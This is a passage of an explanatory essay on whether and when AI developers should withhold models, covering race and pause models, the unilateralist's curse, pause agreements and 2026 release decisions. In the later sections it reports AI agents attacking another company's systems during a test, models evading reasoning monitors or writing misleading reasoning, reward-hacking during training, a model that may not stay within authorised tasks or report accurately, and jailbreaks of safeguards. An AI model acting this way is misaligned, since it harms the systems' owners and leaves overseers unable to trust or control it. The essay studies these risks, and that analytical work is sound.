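Roussel and colleagues use a different model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing the technology with maximum safety, so one state still wins even if both pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, compared with none if a state that paused wins.

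Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. C measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win. When two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 percent.

Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B be the advantage from racing, which is 1.5 in that setting. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when:

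C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when:

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1

In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), the thresholds for evenly matched states are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds", and the table gives an example of each.

| World | What the states do | Example | Value of C |
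|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Evenly matched | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Evenly matched | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader has an 88% chance of winning if both do the same | 1.4 to 3.6 |

In the Trust world, the same technology and values could lead the states to either situation. Subversion arises because a leader with a large advantage can take precautions without losing its lead, while the laggard's only hope of winning is to skip them.

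A pause becomes easier if winning matters less. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the prize, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause when C is above 0.8. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15 percent risk. In this model, cutting more corners is both more dangerous and faster, so a higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes it harder for one state to pause alone. If the risk were 5 percent, C would have to be above 2.9 for a mutual pause and 5.2 for a state to pause alone. At 30 percent, those thresholds would be 0.6 and 21.

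The disagreement with Tan arises because restraint has different effects in the two models. How much the winner takes doesn't explain it, since both papers include cases in which the loser gets nothing. In Tan's model, if one side holds back, the other deploys at once with the same risk, so restraint doesn't make anyone safer. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its win would be safe. If both pause, the danger disappears.

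That last assumption is optimistic, since even careful development may leave some risk. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might still build a dangerous system.

The papers also disagree about what a smaller AI disaster would do. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little by itself, because D cancels out whether the estimate of it rises or falls. In the moratorium model, a warning shot could raise C enough to move two states from Preemption to Trust. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is already rising, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but the thresholds depend on how governments weigh catastrophe against supremacy, which letters and polls don't measure. Tan observes that the United States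 and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 even as experts issued these warnings.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps reconcile the two views. In its model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, it no longer makes sense for both to race all the time, and they can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, and in most of that range both companies would earn more by slowing down together.

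One company can't make everyone slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down earns slightly less than one that keeps racing if its rival never slows, but more if the rival also slows down after catching up. The companies in their model care only about lost profits, so they may race when the people they endanger would want them to stop.

### When everyone means well

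*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but must each judge for themselves what that is. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively makes the decision.

Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

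1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

With 20 such developers, the chance that at least one deploys would be 88 percent. Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 41 percent figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10 percent, but consulting one another wouldn't reduce it.

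The same problem can block good decisions. If a good treaty needs all five members to agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty will fail 41 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to do this. The most obvious is to share evidence and arguments, although people may still disagree afterwards, and some information is too dangerous to share.

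A developer can also adjust its own estimate. The winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their first guess. Similarly, a developer that alone favours release should ask how good the system is likely to be, given that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a developer deciding by itself should act on any positive estimate. If four developers could act, each should do so only if its estimate is positive and at least as large as its typical error.

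The third is to let someone else decide, such as a court, a regulator or a majority of the group. In the five-developer example, giving the decision to any one of them cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 41 percent to 10 percent. A majority vote cuts it to 0.9 percent, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong.

But the cautious majority may be mistaken. Suppose the system would do a lot of good, and each developer has only a 40 percent chance of recognising this (another invented figure). If they act alone, there is a 92 percent chance that somebody releases it. Under majority rule, the chance falls to 32 percent, so people would go without a useful system about two-thirds of the time. That may be acceptable if a harmful release would be irreversible, but it is harder to defend if patients are dying in the meantime.

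Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a similar objection, that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the problem of the two urns, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. But we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and a wider vote that included people outside the government might have supported him.

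The choice of voters matters for AI too. A company that thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build won't have a model to release. A vote among companies with a model would therefore leave out some of the most cautious companies, as well as nearly everyone the system could harm.

### What agreements and verification change

A rule that binds every developer can achieve much more than one developer's restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, compared with 69 months and 6 percent at the common pace that is best for the group.

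The difference arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds and because a head start improves its chance of winning the market. The risk would fall to 12 percent if being early no longer helped a company win, and to 33 percent if companies still competed for the market but each counted all the danger from its own research. The 75 percent figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the competition to match an assumed racing speed. The model is therefore better for comparing remedies than for predicting the risk.

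Rules requiring more safety work have a limited effect on their own. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, partly because the companies would respond by racing harder.

Tan's remedies aim at the same incentives. One would require a developer to deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit the money if it deploys without independent safety certification. The liability would have to be 2D, or 2,000 in the example, to make a selfish developer as careful as the planner. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so this remedy works best for disasters that people would survive.

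The other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the benefits. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. A 25 percent share would only raise the value at which a racing developer deploys the AI from 11 to 22, far below the planner's 233.

Verification is more complicated, because information about rivals can help or harm. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities could increase the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ mostly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't punish anyone for cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same, so the rival gains less by cheating. But if companies hide their internal models for long enough,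 one that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Outside evaluators who can see those models help rivals respond sooner.

Tan expects verification to help both sides relax while neither is close to deploying. Near the end of the race, it could do the opposite, since a country that learns its rival is about to win may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Promising the loser a share of the benefits would make this less tempting.

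*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that agree to pause while continuing safety research. In its main example, which uses illustrative values, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't respond, and an open race is worth 1. A cheater caught in time ends up in the open race, so a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

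The agreement to pause becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate. At the start of the pause, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. Inspectors then have to detect cheating faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to about 32 months, and an agreement to match each other's safety research extends it to about 25. If the countries had equal computing power, the one behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't begin without cheaper monitoring. The calculation leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

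How much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes its programme. If it does, a two-year joint pause cuts the risk from 80 percent to 7 percent in Gan's simulations. If the second country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk with the pause is still 79 percent.

Deterrence also requires each country to be willing to restart the race if it catches the other cheating. When a race would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting, even if that means losing. A country considering cheating can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to restart it becomes believable after about six months. Until then, the countries would need some other reason to keep their word.

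## How have AI companies and governments made this choice?

AI companies have held back models since at least 2019. They rarely publish anything like the two expected values, but their announcements usually show which alternative they had in mind and which dangers worried them. In 2026, the US government began to intervene in these decisions.

### Publishing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English, but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

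OpenAI was choosing between publishing everything at once and publishing in stages, so "not deploying" meant delaying the full model. Waiting was useful because OpenAI could still publish the weights later but could not take them back once published, and researchers could learn from the smaller versions in the meantime. But the lack of misuse of those versions was only weak evidence about the full model, which may have been more attractive to spammers. OpenAI's restraint also lost much of its effect in August, when two graduate students published their own model of the same size.

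### One model, two sets of customers

Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable system in April 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Software companies could use it to repair their products, but criminals could also use it to break into them. Anthropic let some organisations that maintain important software use the model for cybersecurity work only, and didn't offer it to the public.

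Anthropic withheld the model only from the public. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. The alternative to general release was therefore to give defenders a head start. The benefit depends on how long other developers take to build something similar and how quickly people install the fixes. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, called the extra time "a reasonable trade-off".

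Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic never formally planned to make this version of the model generally available, though the case is sometimes described as a cancelled launch. Anthropic's written safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, so it was mainly weighing the harm of more hacking against the benefits of wider use.

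On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement for its November models, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

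A developer that splits a model this way can give most people most of the benefits and still restrict the most dangerous uses. But a Fable user who gets past the safeguards has something close to Mythos.

### When the government steps in

That possibility seems to have worried the US government. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

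Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use, and that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases.

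This is a good argument about the marginal risk of what was demonstrated, because taking away a tool does little for safety if people can do the same thing with another. It is a weaker defence of the whole model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its exceptional hacking abilities, so Fable was comparable to existing models only while its safeguards held. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, though it hoped to make this very expensive and to detect it quickly.

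Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore cannot check the government's side of the comparison. Officials may have been worried about a more serious danger than the one Anthropic saw, or they may not have considered what foreign customers would use instead. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

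Later that month, before GPT-5.6 launched, the administration asked OpenAI to limit it at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later and that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" for such decisions.

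"Not deploying" therefore meant a short delay for most customers and no delay for a chosen few. A national government can bind all its developers at once, which would address a company's complaint that rivals will release something similar. In June 2026, the US government instead sent an order to one company and a request to another, while an executive order set up a voluntary testing scheme.

### Why OpenAI released Astra

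OpenAI faced a hard decision in the summer about Astra, its next major model. On 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model could reach that level: by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

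By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but that it could still release the model. It explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released Astra two days later. The alternatives it discussed were more delay and narrower access. It had already delayed parts of the work for several weeks, and it initially restricted the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

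OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause serious harm: criminals might use it to attack well-defended systems, or it might attack them without being asked. OpenAI took the second danger seriously because its agents had recently attacked another company's systems during a test, although Astra wasn't involved. Because that danger also exists inside the company, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. Its precautions also included monitoring, which it estimated added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

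Much of the published evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, and Sol refused 59 percent. An existing model is the right baseline for a company that already has one on the market, but the comparison also depends on how much harm each failure to refuse does. Sol failed to refuse nearly five times as many requests as Astra (41 percent against 8.5 percent). But Astra is much better at hacking, and if each of its failures did more than five times as much harm, it would still be the more dangerous model. OpenAI has other safeguards that should catch some of these failures, so the real rates of harm would be lower for both models.

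In another test, Sol tried to break into decoy targets 56 percent of the time when OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero, and Astra might have behaved better because it recognised the decoys. OpenAI relies partly on reading Astra's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring.

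*Path to Astra* doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or what people would lose by waiting another three months. It acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, including work by defenders. It doesn't consider what rivals would do during a delay, or whether the people who control such a model might abuse it. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which leaves out the value of not deploying.

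### A release that OpenAI dropped

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standard. The concerns were whether the model stayed within its authorised tasks and accurately reported what it had done. Customers could still use the Astra released in early September, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions.

That makes the decision much easier to defend than a refusal to release any advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new version would have been worth 2 points more than the old one and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 points. The break-even risk of catastrophe is then about 0.2 percent, so OpenAI could have been right to drop GPT-6.1 even if it was quite unsure whether the model was dangerous.

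Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that it was strange even to debate the question, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well because drivers can keep using last year's car. But he also said that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm, so outsiders couldn't repeat the company's reasoning.

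Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, because it might not behave any better elsewhere. A later version might then pass the tests and still be as dangerous as the one OpenAI had dropped.

### What the written rules allow

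The leading companies have written policies for these decisions, and most of these policies set limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early edition found that companies promised to halt development or deployment if their safeguards were insufficient to manage the risks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly agree to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if a model meets that standard.

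A limit on risk doesn't weigh benefits. A company can release a barely useful model that stays under the limit, but must hold back one that exceeds it, even if that model could cure cancer. The company also usually decides what counts as sufficient or acceptable, so the limits are less fixed than they sound. One company can use two definitions of catastrophe. OpenAI has a separate policy for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

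Altman seemed to propose a much stricter limit in September. He told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, this would have ruled out deploying Astra, because its safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it. Like the crudest precautionary principle, it would also have ruled out withholding Astra if there was any chance of an AI catastrophe without it.

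Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger that already existed. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

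These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk, and OpenAI's conditions are sensible. A company that stays safer than the other developer won't become the worst in the industry, but standards could still fall everywhere if each company cites another's release.

The policies keep changing, too. By April 2026, Anthropic was using a third version of its policy, under which it regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, and most of the old one dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. There are good reasons to update such old rules, and OpenAI said it wanted the new ones to cover training as well as deployment. But a limit does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it on reaching it.

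Written rules explain only part of what companies did in the 2026 cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to, and OpenAI released Astra although the model had reached the highest danger level in the company's framework. Executives at both companies had to use their own judgement because the rules didn't settle the decision.

### Safe enough, or better than the alternative?

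Many researchers want companies to justify these judgements with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't cause a major cyberattack, break this into smaller claims about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the monitoring of its users, and give evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim instead of arguing about the model in general.

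*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in one respect by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards a model for doing well. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

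Even a perfect safety case shows only that the risk of deploying is below some limit, not that deploying is better than the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 percent, and that a catastrophe is worth −1,000. A company has a new model that would be worth 3 points more than the one its customers already use, with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. The new model meets the limit, but its expected value is about 2 points lower than that of keeping the old one. Another company has a system that would be worth +100 if no catastrophe occurs, with a 2 percent risk of one. The regulator must reject this system even though its expected value is +78, compared with +5 for doing without it.

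Rejecting a deployment may still lead to a better result than either going ahead or giving up. If the second company could cut the risk to 0.5 percent with a year's work, and the delay reduced the benefits from 100 to 95, the expected value would rise from +78 to about +90. A company that only had to do better than not deploying could have deployed at +78, without the extra work.

Fixed limits on risk also prevent a company from justifying a release by predicting enormous benefits. A company that weighs benefits against risks itself can nearly always do this, and its predictions are hard to disprove. This is a reason to keep the limit and also require the developer to describe the realistic alternatives and explain why deploying now is better than each of them. The developer of GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to compare it with the existing Astra. For a system far beyond anything on the market,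 the developer would have to compare deploying now with waiting a year, restricting access and whatever rivals were about to do.

### Models that may stay inside the company

AI companies often make heavy use of models they hold back from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used for coding and other work, and said it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so it doesn't necessarily consider an unreleased model too dangerous to release.

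*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

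They worry partly about training. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable, but it can also teach them to get around restrictions when cheating earns a higher score. Researchers used to rely on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, but her sources say some of the newest internal models hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

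Two dozen people can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But their evidence deserves weight because they know about models that outsiders can't test. Several also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a company's own safety case can't remove that conflict of interest.

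One option under discussion is for companies to keep their best models internal permanently and give the public only what the models produce. This could preserve some large benefits. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, anyone could read the proof without access to the model. People could also benefit from a new drug this way, but they wouldn't get the everyday help that comes from using the model themselves.

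Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It calls for isolated computing environments during research, and for alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use.

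Anthropic is right about this. Outsiders can't easily misuse a model that stays inside the company, but it may still act against its developers or help design a more dangerous successor. Keeping it secret permanently also makes its owners more likely to abuse it, because no government, competitor or critic could match or even inspect their abilities. Staff who think a model is too dangerous to release therefore need to compare releasing it, using it only internally, and not using it at all.

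### Proposals to slow everyone down

By September 2026, executives and researchers at leading AI companies were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain them because they thought they couldn't safely slow down alone (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. At a staff meeting, Altman reportedly discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026), though agreement might be hard to reach.

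If AI companies slowed down together, not deploying would give everyone time to work on safety instead of leaving a rival to deploy. Proposals for such a slowdown differ mainly in what would hold the companies back and for how long.

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators inside the companies and moves on to agreements between companies and then between governments. In September, he said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In November, he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the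 frontier.

OpenAI also asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and international standards for when development should slow or stop. He wanted the requirements to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems. He also backed four California bills, including one to create a process for approving independent safety assessors. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop if proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk.

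On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that depend on capability instead of time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold, and the first test would be how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models, rather than only withholding them from deployment, to improve their safety and security. The summary doesn't date the pause, which may be the one from the summer. OpenAI describes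 the pause as a competitive sacrifice and cites this as a reason for shared rules.

A capability limit needs a way to measure capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

The "typical" probability is the geometric mean. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict better tend to be more capable in general.

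Perplexity is a single number that different companies could calculate in the same way, as long as they used the same text and allowed for differences in how their models divide it up. But predicting text is a different skill from hacking or deceiving people. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and according to Mills's sources, that kind of training is a main cause of both recent progress and recent danger. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous, unless the other tests detected the change.

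The two approaches also fail in different ways. A fixed delay of 60 or 90 days ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. A threshold that requires developers to demonstrate safety might delay them for years, or not at all if the demonstration is easy. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring test.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a demanding test of monitoring could stop a company whose models hide their reasoning. But the criticism is fair to the present draft, which can't stop anyone because it has no number, no pass mark and no named judge.

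Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI and health at Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that slowing down wasn't the point, and that the more AI companies talk about it, the less change people see. He wants governments to write clear, enforceable rules. OpenAI's record is more mixed than that. It paused training and abandoned a release, at some expense, but it also released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. Barez sees real momentum for a slowdown, but worries that companies could capture the regulation for their own benefit, and that nobody has settled what to do during a pause.

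The US government has moved towards some of these ideas. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, though he still wants legislation. He also applauds the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't reveal whether either is secretly training a more powerful model, which both would need to know before agreeing to wait.
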